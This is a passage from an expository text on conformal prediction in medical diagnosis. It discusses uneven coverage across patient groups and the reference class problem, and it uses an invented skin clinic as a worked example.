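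The two limits also combine. The clinic's threshold may cover only 88.4 percent of patients overall, missing 11.6 percent. If all the misses fall in a group that makes up half the patients, coverage in that group drops to about 77 percent, below the earlier minimum of 80 percent.

A group can get a better guarantee from its own threshold. In the first section, the clinic had 40 past patients under 25 and used the 37th of their scores as the threshold for that group. Under the common threshold, these patients have no guarantee because they make up only 4 percent of the records. Their own threshold gives average coverage of 37/41, or 90.2 percent. But with n = 40, the Beta calculation gives a 13 percent chance that this threshold covers fewer than 85 percent of patients under 25.

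### Gaps that researchers have measured

The bound gives only the lowest possible coverage. The 62 percent coverage for black patients in the invented clinic in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* is well above that minimum, since a group that makes up 5 percent of cases could have no coverage at all. The paper's measured shortfall for melanoma is more informative. It is an average over five trained networks and ten draws of 500 calibration images each, so one unlucky calibration set probably didn't cause it. The shortfall appeared even though the prediction sets used the score that adds up probabilities from the most likely label down, which is supposed to even out coverage.

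Uneven coverage also makes the overall figure depend on the mix of cases. When the same team changed the proportions of the diagnoses in a set of tissue images, overall coverage no longer met its target. If the share of unpigmented lesions at the skin clinic doubled from 5 to 10 percent, its overall coverage would fall from 90 to about 85 percent, even with the same model and threshold.

The most detailed figures on groups of patients come from research on Alzheimer's disease. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, 2026) used data from a single visit to predict a patient's later brain scans, protein levels and cognitive scores. They put a band around each prediction and counted a later visit as covered only if all the measurements fell within their bands. Before looking at coverage, they chose, for most attributes, the group they expected to be at highest risk.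 The table gives some of their results at a 90 percent level, for one of their two models and a study of 400 people.

| Group | Test visits | Coverage with one threshold for everyone | Coverage with the group's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Non-white patients | 81 | 95.1% | 81.5% |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% |
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% |
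| More severe dementia on a clinical scale | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% |

When Zhong and colleagues used one threshold for everyone, coverage for groups at high clinical or genetic risk fell an average of 6.1 percentage points below the stated level across two studies and two models. The average shortfall for demographic groups was 0.0 points, but coverage was about 5 points short for patients aged 80 and over and up to 9 points short for those with little schooling. Zhong and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the high-risk groups to the model making large errors more often for very ill patients. A threshold that suits the whole population is therefore too tight for these patients, however many records are used to set it.

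The low figures in the last column have a different cause. Each calibration set held only about 73 people, so some groups had a handful of members or fewer. The usual rule gives such a small group an infinite threshold, but the team used the group's highest score instead. With n members, this threshold covers n/(n + 1) of new cases on average, or 75 percent for a group of three. The team could bring nearly every group up to its target by pooling scores from several rounds of calibration and never letting a group's threshold fall below the common one. This made the bands about twice as wide for the patients with more severe dementia.

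The 82.5 percent is 33 visits out of 40, so even if the visits were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 68 to 91 percent. In the study and model shown in the table, the common threshold was more than a point short in only 6 of 18 comparisons. The abstract states that population-level bands fell short for high-risk groups in 57 of 68 comparisons, but that figure probably counts comparisons in which either method failed. The average shortfall of 6.1 points is better evidence that coverage drops with severity.

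An earlier study supports the same conclusion. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025) predicted how the volume of two brain structures would change in 2,200 people. When they calibrated on everyone together at a 90 percent level, their bands for the hippocampus, a structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, had less than 90 percent coverage in most groups. These included the 765 people with mild cognitive impairment, the 161 with two copies of the APOE4 gene and the 87 Asian participants. The first group made up 35 percent of the sample, so under the bound its coverage could have been as low as 71 percent. The other two made up 7 and 4 percent, which is too small for the bound to guarantee any coverage.

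Separate calibration brought all the groups up to 90 percent, with wider bands. But a calibration set of 414 people would contain only about 16 Asian participants, so their threshold would be the highest of about 16 scores. For the brain's ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that grow as tissue is lost, several groups, including women and the Asian and black participants, already reached 90 percent with the common threshold. So the groups that fall below 90 percent with a common threshold can change depending on what the model predicts, even among the same people.

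Not every study finds large gaps. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) compared coverage by age, sex, body part and lesion type in skin images, and by age, sex, smoking and betel chewing in mouth images. Coverage was fairly stable across most groups, but the size of the prediction sets varied. For a clinic, this is better than uneven coverage, because a doctor can see from a larger set that the prediction is uncertain.

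### Why no method can promise 90 percent to every patient

No useful method can guarantee 90 percent coverage to each patient, given her exact features, for every possible population. Vovk proved this, as did Lei and Wasserman in 2014, and Barber and colleagues state the result for numerical outcomes. A method with this guarantee would produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every combination of features, except combinations that a positive share of patients have in common.

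For the clinic's two labels, the set {benign, malignant} is the equivalent of an infinite interval. By the same reasoning, a method with a 90 percent individual guarantee would have to give both labels to at least 80 percent of patients. The model in the first section that ignored the photograph and returned a random number also gave both labels to 80 percent of patients.

No two photographs are identical, so the clinic has no past case with exactly this patient's features. It can't rule out from its records that lesions exactly like hers are always malignant, even if slightly different ones are nearly always benign, and a method that assumes nothing has to allow for this. The exception for shared features matters in practice, because a clinic that recorded only sex and age band would see each combination many times and could calibrate on each one separately. Statisticians can also assume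 that similar patients have similar outcomes. Coverage for an individual can then approach the stated level as the data grow, but how reliable this is depends on the assumption.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would help. Instead of guaranteeing 90 percent coverage for every patient, a method might guarantee it for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however the group is defined. The counting argument shows that running the whole system at the level 1 − αδ is an easy way to do this. For groups of 5 percent or more, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, so αδ is 0.005 and the system runs at 99.5 percent. Even if all the misses fell within one group of 5 percent, they would make up only a tenth of that group.

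Their main theorem shows that no method can do this much more cheaply. If L(p) is the shortest average length that intervals can have with overall coverage p, when one knows the population exactly, then any method that keeps the promise has an average length of at least the smallest value of

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαδ), for c between 0 and 1.

At c = 1 this is L(1 − αδ), the easy method's target length. Smaller values of c allow a trick in which the method runs at an even higher level and then gives some patients an empty set at random, which reduces length without helping anyone. Keeping the promise therefore requires intervals about as long as those from running everything at 99.5 percent. If the errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for everyone, the intervals become about 1.7 times as wide as at 90 percent. Errors with heavier tails would widen them by more.

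At the clinic, 99.5 percent coverage would put the threshold at the 995th of the 999 scores. That score, from an unpigmented lesion, is 0.95, so the set would include any label with a probability of at least 0.05. The woman with an unpigmented lesion would then receive {benign, malignant}, but so would the patient whose lesion the model rated 0.93 benign and everyone else whose more likely label has a probability of 0.95 or less. The clinic would protect patients with unpigmented lesions by making its sets much less informative for many others.

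A promise about every group is so hard to keep because "every group" includes collections of patients that nobody would think of naming. A promise about a limited list of groups is much easier to keep. When the groups may overlap, Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for each group and give each patient the highest threshold among her groups. This works well when the list is simple compared with the number of records. It fails when the list is very rich, for instance when it contains every neighborhood of similar patients and the number of recorded features is more than about twice the number of records. With 999 records this happens at about 2,000 features, and a photograph has far more pixels than that. The clinic can therefore make promises about groups defined by a few facts such as age and sex, and it has to decide which groups to include.

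### How close ordinary coverage comes to the worst case

These limits describe the worst case and do not predict actual coverage. If the floor for a fifth of the patients is 50 percent, coverage in that group may still be 90 or 95 percent. The impossibility theorem also concerns what a method can guarantee for every population, so a method may still come close to individual coverage in the population a clinic actually has. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, point out that the quality of an individual's prediction set depends heavily on the model's original estimate and on the score built from it. In settings they call easy, ordinary conformal prediction already controls individual coverage well, and their more demanding method gives sets of similar size.

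A clinic can try to measure how uneven its coverage is. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, turn this into a prediction problem:

1. Issue sets for a fresh batch of cases with known outcomes, and record for each case whether the set contained the outcome.
2. Train a second model on some of these cases to predict success or failure from the case's features.
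3. On the remaining cases, compare its predictions with a constant forecast at the target level. If the second model does reliably better, then coverage depends on the features and individual coverage fails.

With a suitable scoring rule, the size of the second model's improvement estimates the average distance between individual coverage and the target. The estimate tends to be too low, because an imperfect second model misses some of the variation in coverage. In an illustration with artificial data, the average distance was about 7.6 percentage points for a method that didn't adapt its sets to the case, and much closer to zero for a better-adapted method. A better-adapted method can therefore narrow the gap considerably, but it isn't guaranteed to.

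An average distance from the target can conceal a large shortfall for a few people. The skin clinic's true average is about 9 points, because coverage is 90 points below the target for 5 percent of its patients and nearly 5 points above it for the rest. That 5 percent is one kind of patient, who never gets a correct set, but a manager who saw only the 9 might think coverage was moderately uneven for everyone.

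Looking for the worst group can make coverage seem lower than it is. Suppose a clinic checks 20 separate groups of 40 patients, and the true coverage in each is exactly 90 percent. There is still about a 57 percent chance that at least one group will have observed coverage of 80 percent or less. A low figure for one small group is a reason to collect more cases from that group before the doctor tells its members that the prediction sets work less well for them.

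## Choosing the group to which a case is referred

A clinic that checks its coverage group by group gets several figures, and most patients belong to more than one group. Suppose the skin clinic follows up 1,000 new patients until it knows every diagnosis. The prediction sets contained the correct diagnosis for 90 percent of all the patients, 95 percent of those over 70 and 78 percent of those with a scalp lesion. The next patient is a 75-year-old woman with a scalp lesion. All three figures are correct and each describes a group she belongs to, so the doctor has to choose among them.

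### Narrow classes and homogeneous ones

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in the nineteenth century. He wrote that every person has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, would live to sixty-one. That chance could be estimated from Englishmen, fifty-year-olds or consumptives, and each group would give a different answer.

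Hans Reichenbach, who gave the reference class problem its name, proposed in 1949 that one should use the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. A narrower class takes in more of what is known about the person, but without the demand for reliability, narrowing leads to a class with one member. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) illustrates this with Charles Shonubi, whom officers arrested at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled. The trial court first multiplied his last load by eight, which in effect made Shonubi his own reference class, but the judgment was overturned because it lacked "specific evidence". An analysis of 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport then replaced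 that calculation. Shonubi also belonged to the class of toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody suggested estimating his loads from theirs.

Reichenbach's rule also assumes that there is a narrowest class. Patients over 70 and patients with scalp lesions are both narrower groups than "everyone at the clinic", but neither contains the other. Hájek adds that "reliable" is vague about how many cases are enough.

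Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, asked instead for the broadest homogeneous class. His method starts with everyone and splits the class by each fact that changes the probability of the outcome, and by no other fact. A fact C matters to an outcome B within a class A if P(B ∣ A and C) differs from P(B ∣ A). At the clinic, B is "the set contains the diagnosis". Whether the lesion is pigmented matters a great deal, because the sets never contain the diagnosis for unpigmented lesions. The day of the appointment presumably doesn't matter, so splitting by it would only leave fewer cases in each class.

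Salmon's rule is the better guide to which facts to use, but nobody can confirm that a class satisfies it. Homogeneity requires that no possible split would change the rate, and finite data can't establish that, as Roth and Tolbert point out in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*. If the sets were right for 80 of 100 patients, some combination of birthdays and postcodes will separate the 80 from the 20 perfectly. The records alone don't show whether that split would hold for new patients. Salmon accepted a weaker version, in which a class is homogeneous if it accounts for every known relevant fact. A clinic that hasn't noticed its trouble with unpigmented lesions could meet this standard and still give those patients a badly wrong figure.

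### The gatecrashers at the rodeo

Philosophers often discuss the problem using L. Jonathan Cohen's 1977 story about people who enter a rodeo without paying. Roth and Tolbert use a version by Renée Bolinger. Of 1,000 people at the rodeo, only 10 paid. The crowd includes 10 former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The chance that he didn't pay is 99 percent based on the whole crowd, 10 percent based on the former Scouts, and 33 percent based on the Canadians.

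The counts are complete, so collecting more data wouldn't help. Reichenbach's rule doesn't settle which probability to use for Alfred either, because he is the only Canadian Scout and the next narrowest classes give 10 and 33 percent. Roth and Tolbert take the case to show that evidence can support several probabilities at once, with no reason to prefer one of them.

The counts in this version do settle whether Alfred paid, though this is hard to see from the three percentages. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one payer was both a Scout and a Canadian. Only Alfred is both, so he paid. If eleven people had paid, the counts would fit either answer and the puzzle would work as intended. This slip doesn't affect the general point, but it suggests that it is useful to check what two groups' figures together imply about the people who belong to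 both before choosing between the groups.

### A patient in two groups

The same habit helps with the 75-year-old woman. The clinic recorded age and lesion site for its 1,000 patients, so it can break the results down by both. The table shows how many sets were right.

| | Scalp | Elsewhere | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | 80 of 100 | 395 of 400 | 475 of 500 (95%) |
| 70 or under | 76 of 100 | 349 of 400 | 425 of 500 (85%) |
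| All ages | 156 of 200 (78%) | 744 of 800 (93%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

Coverage for patients like her in both respects is 80 percent. With only the totals, the doctor could still work out a range. The sets were wrong for 25 of the patients over 70. Even if all 25 were among the 100 who also had scalp lesions, the sets would have been right for the other 75, so coverage for patients in both groups had to be between 75 and 100 percent.

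The clinic might try to remove the conflict by recalibrating until both groups have 90 percent coverage. The doctor would then see the same figure for either group, but she still wouldn't know the coverage for patients who belong to both. A larger clinic might have 1,000 patients over 70 and 1,000 with scalp lesions, with 100 patients in both groups. At 90 percent coverage, the sets may miss 100 patients in each group. Those could be the same 100 patients who are in both groups, and the overlap would then have zero coverage. This is the previous section's counting argument for small groups, applied to an overlap. At the original clinic, half of the patients with scalp lesions are in both groups, so 90 percent coverage in each group would guarantee at least 80 percent coverage in the overlap.

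Equal figures across groups can also hide a problem in combinations of attributes. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a classifier does badly on white women and black men and well on everyone else. Each race and each sex contains four cases the classifier handles badly and four it handles well, so comparing the races and then the sexes would show no difference.

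### Two valid methods, two different sets

A guarantee for both of the woman's groups doesn't determine which set she gets. Suppose the model gives her lesion a 0.70 probability of being benign and a 0.30 probability of being malignant, so the benign label scores 0.30 and the malignant label scores 0.70.

One clinic follows Barber and colleagues and gives each patient the highest threshold among her groups. If the thresholds are 0.50 for patients over 70 and 0.75 for scalp lesions, the patient who belongs to both groups gets 0.75 and receives {benign, malignant}. A second clinic calibrates each of the four cells of the table separately. If the threshold for her cell is 0.65, she receives {benign}. Both clinics' prediction sets cover at least 90 percent of patients over 70 and at least 90 percent of patients with scalp lesions, on average over calibration sets.

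A third approach adds up adjustments to the threshold, such as a decrease for age and an increase for the scalp. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), which develops this approach, argues that the highest-threshold method can produce sets far larger than necessary and that separate cells require groups that don't overlap. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantees to overlapping groups that depend on the diagnosis as well as the patient's features.

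*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) compares two exactly valid ways of handling overlapping groups. The first calibrates a set for each group and issues their union. The second calibrates the finished set directly, using one threshold strict enough for every group. In the paper's experiments, which include scores from a study of diabetic eye disease, the second method could give smaller sets, but it could also give larger ones when the groups needed very different thresholds. A prediction set described as "90 percent for your group" therefore depends on the method as well as the group, so two clinics can both make that claim truthfully and still give the same patient different prediction sets.

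### The cost of a narrow group

Calibrating the woman's cell separately gave the most specific answer, but each additional fact used to define a group leaves fewer cases to calibrate on. A group needs at least 1/α − 1 past cases before its own threshold can exclude any label and still guarantee coverage. That is 9 cases at a 90 percent level, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent.

Aldirawi and Guo show that the limit given in the first section applies to any fixed rule that uses only the group's own cases, not just the standard recipe. Suppose a group has eight past cases, all with low scores, and a rule sets a finite threshold. The rule has to work for every exchangeable population, including one in which exactly one patient in the batch of nine scores above that threshold. The new patient is that one with probability 1/9, or 11.1 percent, which exceeds the permitted 10 percent. Any such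 rule must therefore include every label. Borrowing information from other groups can get around the limit, but the guarantee then depends on more than the group's own cases.

Nine cases are enough for an informative set, but a stable one takes closer to 200, by the Beta calculation in the previous section. At a 99 percent level, a group with the minimum of 99 cases has a 14 percent chance of a miss rate above 2 percent, twice the nominal rate.

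Grouping patients by several traits at once quickly leaves few cases in each group. Seven yes-or-no facts divide patients into 128 cells, so a clinic with 999 records would average fewer than eight per cell. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) shows the effect on actual prediction sets. The table gives average set sizes for one group in a problem with four possible labels.

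| How the method calibrates | 2,000 cases | 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 1.76 labels | 1.14 labels |
| Each trait separately | 3.51 labels | 2.61 labels |
| Every combination of traits | 4.00 labels | 3.87 labels |
| Traits that the method selects as problematic | 2.98 labels | 1.91 labels |

With 2,000 cases, calibrating every combination meant listing nearly every label for nearly everyone. The single threshold already covered 90.9 percent of this particular group, so its members gained nothing from the larger sets. The last row comes from a method that identifies poorly covered groups and protects only those. It enlarged the sets less than calibrating every combination did, but still noticeably.

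### Choosing classes by a statistical criterion

If too few facts make a class crude and too many make it unreliable, a statistical criterion might find the right number. Edward Cheng proposed this in 2009 in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, partly so that the two sides in a lawsuit would have a common way to contest each other's statistics. He treats each way of grouping people as a statistical model and compares the models with a standard measure such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

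AIC = 2p − 2 ln L.

Here p is the number of quantities the model estimates, and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed data. A lower AIC is better. Dividing the groups more finely never lowers L, because the model fits the existing data at least as well, but each additional group adds a penalty of 2 to the AIC.

The clinic can apply this to its 1,000 results. Each model estimates one coverage rate per group.

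| Grouping | Rates estimated | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 1 | 652 |
| By age | 2 | 625 |
| By site | 2 | 621 |
| By age and site together | 4 | 577 |

The criterion clearly favors the four cells, so the doctor would use 80 percent for the 75-year-old woman. It also rejects irrelevant splits. If the clinic divided its patients by whether they were born in an odd-numbered month and found 52 misses in one half and 48 in the other, AIC would rise to 654.

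Cheng's proposal works well for this kind of choice, where the clinic has a short list of recorded facts and plenty of cases. But it ranks only the groupings that someone suggests, and it scores each by how well it fits the whole population rather than one person. Buchholz adds that it fails when thousands of features might matter, as with the pixels of a photograph. A model that used all the relevant features would overfit, meaning it would learn chance patterns in its data that don't recur in new cases. A criterion that kept the model simple enough to avoid this would discard features that matter.

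Buchholz argues that some deep neural networks avoid this dilemma and so overcome some instances of the reference class problem. He limits this claim to predictions from large, detailed data sets. These networks use a very large number of features, which he compares to a very narrow class, but they train on enough cases to be reliable. Researchers have found that many of them predict new cases accurately even after fitting their training data perfectly, so narrowness doesn't seem to make their predictions less reliable, as it usually would.

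Roth and Tolbert disagree with Buchholz. Researchers can train several equally accurate networks that often give different predictions for the same person, and Roth and Tolbert call this strong evidence against his view. Their reply seems right about the single case. A patient whose lesion one network rates 0.9 benign and another rates 0.4 is in the same position as Alfred, and knowing that both networks are accurate on average doesn't help her. Buchholz does have a point about prediction across many cases, where a good network may well beat any grouping that a person could write down. But the clinic's own model uses the whole photograph and still gives confident but wrong predictions for every unpigmented lesion.

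### Testing two forecasts where they differ

Disagreement between models can also show where to look for errors. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) turns this into a procedure for any two models that forecast a yes-or-no outcome, provided that their owners agree on the data or on how to sample it.

At the clinic, two doctors forecast the probability that a patient's set contains her diagnosis. One uses only age and gives 95 percent for patients over 70 and 85 percent for the rest. The other uses only the site and gives 78 percent for the scalp and 93 percent elsewhere. Each doctor's forecasts match the results in the groups that doctor uses. The doctors decide to tolerate differences of up to 10 percentage points.

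1. They find the patients for whom their forecasts differ by more than that. These are the 100 patients over 70 with scalp lesions, who get 95 percent from one doctor and 78 from the other.
2. They separate the patients for whom the first forecast is higher from those for whom the second is higher. Here the first is higher for all 100.
3. They compare both forecasts with what happened to these patients. The sets were right for 80 percent, so the age forecast is 15 points too high and the site forecast 2 points too low.
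4. They correct the worse forecast by the size of its error. The first doctor now says 80 percent for these patients and keeps her other forecasts.
5. They return to the first step and stop when few or no large differences remain. In this example, one round is enough.

The procedure works because when two forecasts are more than 10 points apart on average, at least one must be more than 5 points from the observed rate. Correcting that forecast lowers the model's average squared error across all patients by the group's share times the square of the correction, which here is 0.1 × 0.15², or 0.00225. In general, if a share s of patients have forecasts more than ε apart, the doctors can find a correction that removes at least sε²/8 from one model's average squared error. Since squared error can't fall below zero, the rounds must end.

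The cases on which the two doctors disagree form a reference class that neither had considered, and it is large enough to test. A 95 percent confidence interval for 80 successes in 100 runs from about 71 to 87 percent, which rules out the first doctor's prediction of 95 percent. The doctors needed only modest data because their disagreement was large, but a general guarantee takes more. Roth and Tolbert calculate that roughly 34,000 cases would bring two reasonably good models within 5 points of each other for 95 percent of people. This number doesn't grow with the amount of detail recorded about each person, even though narrow groups quickly run out of cases. The procedure needs a large class on which the models differ, but the people in it don't have to be exactly like the patient.

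If two models disagree substantially about a large share of people, an institution that makes many predictions can always test and improve one of them, so the two can't stay equally well supported. But Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that the reference class problem remains for a single prediction.

One reason is that two forecasters can agree and both be wrong. Suppose the 20 wrong sets among the 100 patients all belonged to people with unpigmented lesions. Both doctors now give each of those sets about an 80 percent chance of being right, though all 20 were certain to be wrong. A third forecaster who looked at pigment would disagree with them, and the process would start again. Roth and colleagues accept this, and note that no one could tell from outcomes alone whether it rains each day with probability one half or someone picked a random half of the days in advance to be rainy.

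Two reconciled models will also still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is in the 1 percent for whom this happens. Because few people are in his position, they say it is practical for an institution to send such cases to a panel of experts, or to use whichever forecast is more favorable to the person. That is sensible advice about how to treat Kasey, but they can't say what his true probability is.

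The condition that both parties agree on the population also matters. If one doctor compares the woman with this clinic's patients and another compares her with patients nationwide, their forecasts may differ because the populations do. The procedure can't determine which population she should be compared with.

### An order of work

None of these methods identifies the one correct group for a patient, but a clinic can still choose a group in a way that is hard to manipulate and easy to explain.

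1. Name the groups before looking at the results. Five yes-or-no facts already define 242 groups besides "everyone", if each fact may also be ignored, and some of those groups will look good or bad by luck. Someone who chooses afterwards can nearly always find a flattering figure. A clinic that wants to search for badly covered groups should test what it finds on new cases, or use a method whose guarantee allows for the search, like the one that Xu and colleagues propose.
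2. Prefer groups with a reason to differ. Hair and sun damage could plausibly make a scalp lesion harder to photograph, while a birth month could not. A medical reason is the best available substitute for the proof of homogeneity that data can't give. Some traits also raise legal questions, which a later section takes up.
3. Check the overlaps. The clinic should count how many patients belong to each pair of named groups and look at coverage there when the numbers allow it. When they don't, the counting argument still gives a lower limit.
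4. Report the lowest well-estimated figure among the patient's groups. The clinic should decide in advance how many cases "well-estimated" requires, because the lowest of many small-sample figures will usually be too low. If a narrower group meets the requirement, its figure replaces those of the broader groups that contain it.

The last step is a cautious convention, not an estimate of the patient's own probability. It suits a clinic where wrongly trusting a set is worse than wrongly doubting one, but other clinics might choose differently. If the skin clinic requires 200 cases, the doctor has figures of 90, 95 and 78 percent for the 75-year-old woman and uses the 78. The 100 patients who share both her age group and her lesion site are too few, but their figure of 80 percent suggests that 78 isn't far off. If the clinic required only 100 cases, the doctor would use the 80.

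## Revising the figure once the prediction set is known

The doctor could use 78, 80 or 90 percent for the 75-year-old woman, and all three figures are based on facts the clinic has before it runs the model. Once the clinic has her prediction set, it can also use the set itself, by checking how often sets like hers have contained the true outcome.

Suppose the clinic audits 1,000 later patients, 200 of whom turned out to have malignant lesions, and sorts them by the set they received.

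| Set issued | Patients | Benign | Malignant | Sets that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {benign} | 700 | 651 | 49 | 651 (93%) |
| {malignant} | 150 | 51 | 99 | 99 (66%) |
| {benign, malignant} | 150 | 98 | 52 | 150 (100%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 900 (90%) |

Overall coverage is exactly 90 percent, but none of the three sets was right 90 percent of the time. A patient who receives {benign} has a 7 percent chance of malignancy (95 percent interval about 5 to 9 percent), well below the 20 percent for all patients. A patient who receives {malignant} has a 66 percent chance of cancer (58 to 73 percent), so a doctor who told her "90 percent" would badly overstate it. The set with both labels can't be wrong, but it is still informative. Of the 150 patients who received it, 52 had cancer, so it raises the chance from 20 to about 35 percent.

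The table's columns show coverage for each diagnosis. The sets included the right label for 99 + 52 = 151 of the 200 malignant lesions, or 75.5 percent, and for 749 of the 800 benign ones, or 93.6 percent. The 75.5 percent is useful for judging the clinic's system, which leaves the malignant label out of the set for about a quarter of cancers, but not for advising an undiagnosed patient. The clinic could raise it by calibrating each diagnosis separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this guarantees the chosen coverage within each diagnosis, although a diagnosis with too few past cases then goes into every set. Among patients whose set is {benign}, the share who have cancer would still depend on how common cancer is among the clinic's patients.

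### Sets that are always right or always wrong

With two possible labels, only a set with one label leaves any doubt about whether it is right. A set with both labels is always right, and an empty set is always wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, treat the single-label sets as the system's real predictions and ask how often they are wrong. Every miss is either an empty set or a wrong single label, so if α is the actual miss rate,

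P(wrong ∣ one label) = (α − P(empty)) / P(one label).

If the clinic issues no empty sets, all the misses fall on patients with a single label, and the miss rate among those patients in the audit is 0.10/0.85, or 11.8 percent. In that case, single-label sets are right less often than sets overall if any patient receives both labels.

Once the prediction set is known, the chance that it contains the true label can be far from the coverage level. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* gives two ways to reach 90 percent coverage when there are two possible labels. In the first, 80 percent of patients get a correct single label, 10 percent get a wrong one and 10 percent get both labels, so single labels are right eight times out of nine. In the second, 90 percent get both labels and 10 percent get a wrong single label, so single labels are never right.

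The formula also implies that single labels become more reliable on average when a method issues more of them at the same coverage, with no empty sets, because the same number of misses is spread over more patients. This is a point in favor of methods such as the one in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025), which balances the number of single-label sets against average set size. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues warn that α in the formula has to be the miss rate for the calibration set in use. Some earlier papers ignored this, so their error rates for single labels were only approximately right, and only for large calibration sets.

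With more than two labels, single-label sets can instead be right more often than the stated level, because a set of two or three labels can also miss. *Pitfalls* reports that this happened on HAM10K, a collection of skin images with seven diagnoses. The paper attributes the result to the network's own confidence, not the conformal step, which doesn't control the accuracy of single-label sets. It recommends selective classification instead, which looks for a confidence cut-off above which the model's answers reach a target accuracy, with a chosen probability that the cut-off achieves this.

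Empty sets are most likely when the model is accurate. Suppose its more likely label is right for 97 percent of patients and the clinic asks for 90 percent coverage. At most 3 percent of patients can receive a wrong single label, so if the sets miss the diagnosis for 10 percent, at least 7 percent must receive an empty set. For those patients, the chance that the set contains the diagnosis is zero, whatever the stated coverage level.

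Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret an empty set as a sign that the case is unfamiliar, and a set with both labels as a sign that it is ambiguous. This interpretation doesn't suit the clinic's score, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and so can't both be low. An empty set means instead that they were close to even. In the first section, one patient, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, received both labels at one threshold and neither at a lower one.

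### Recognizable and relevant subsets

In *The Nature of Probability* (1958), a lecture given in 1957, the statistician Ronald Fisher gave a general account of when an overall rate applies to a single case. He set three requirements for a probability statement. There must be a reference set in which one can measure the frequency, the case must belong to that set, and "No relevant sub-set can be recognized." A subset is relevant if its frequency differs from that of the whole set, and recognizable if one can tell beforehand that the case belongs to it.

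Fisher's example is a gambler who bets that a die will show an ace. Throws made on a Friday are recognizable, but they produce aces as often as other throws, so they aren't relevant. Throws that land on an odd number are highly relevant, but nobody can recognize them before the die lands. Fisher imagines that a student with a gift for precognition sits beside the gambler and nudges him when an ace is coming. If a third of the throws with a nudge are aces, the gambler's probability after a nudge is a third, not a sixth. If the student proves to have no gift, the probability goes back to a sixth.

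The success rate doesn't depend on the day of the appointment, so knowing the day gives the doctor no reason to revise the figure. Coverage for malignant lesions is 75.5 percent, but she can't apply that rate to a patient because she can't tell in advance which lesions are malignant. She does see the prediction set before she knows the diagnosis, and the success rate differs from one set to another, so she can use the set to revise the figure.

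Fisher needed this condition for his fiducial argument, which was meant to give probabilities for an unknown quantity without using prior probabilities. In 1956 he claimed that Student's t interval, the textbook interval for an average, met it. Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, recounts how Buehler and Feddersen refuted this claim in 1963 by finding a recognizable subset of samples with different coverage. Even a standard method can fail the condition, so we need to check for such subsets when using an overall rate.

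Buehler had already made the idea precise in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences* (1959), and Robinson generalized it in 1979. Casella explains in *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets* that, in their work, a subset of possible data is relevant if coverage within it is always above or always below the stated level by at least some fixed amount, whatever the true value of the unknown quantity. If coverage is always on the same side but without a fixed gap, the subset is semirelevant. Robinson thought that banning all semirelevant subsets with low coverage would be too strict, because the t interval and most other methods with a guarantee have them.

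The group of patients who receive both labels passes Buehler's test without an audit, because its coverage is 100 percent in any population. The 66 percent coverage for {malignant} applies to this clinic's patients, and the clinic had to measure it.

Robinson framed his criteria in terms of bets. The receptionist in the second section was willing to bet nine dollars against one that a patient's set was right. Suppose a colleague who can see the sets takes the other side only when the set is {malignant}. Over the 150 such patients, he wins nine dollars 51 times and loses one dollar 99 times, so he ends up $360 ahead. Anyone who can see the set should therefore use a different figure.

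Casella takes an extreme case from the statistician Debabrata Basu. Someone wants a 95 percent set for an unknown number between 0 and 1, and draws an unrelated random number. If the draw is below 0.05, he reports a fixed part of the range, such as the lower half. If it is above 0.95, he reports the rest of the range, and otherwise he reports the whole range. Wherever the unknown number lies, the reported set contains it 95 percent of the time. But the whole range always contains the number, and each of the two parts either always contains it or never does.

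### Spreading 90 percent over the labels

A doctor without an audit may try to work out a patient's chances from the 90 percent coverage level. She divides 90 percent among the labels in the set, in proportion to how common each diagnosis is among her patients, and gives the remaining 10 percent to the labels outside it. Hullman and colleagues describe this as a plausible mistake. In their example, three conditions have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95 percent set contains the last two. The doctor would give those two 63 and 32 percent, and the first 5 percent.

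At the skin clinic, where 80 percent of lesions are benign, the method gives these chances of malignancy.

| Set issued | Spreading the 90 percent | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| {benign} | 10% | 7% |
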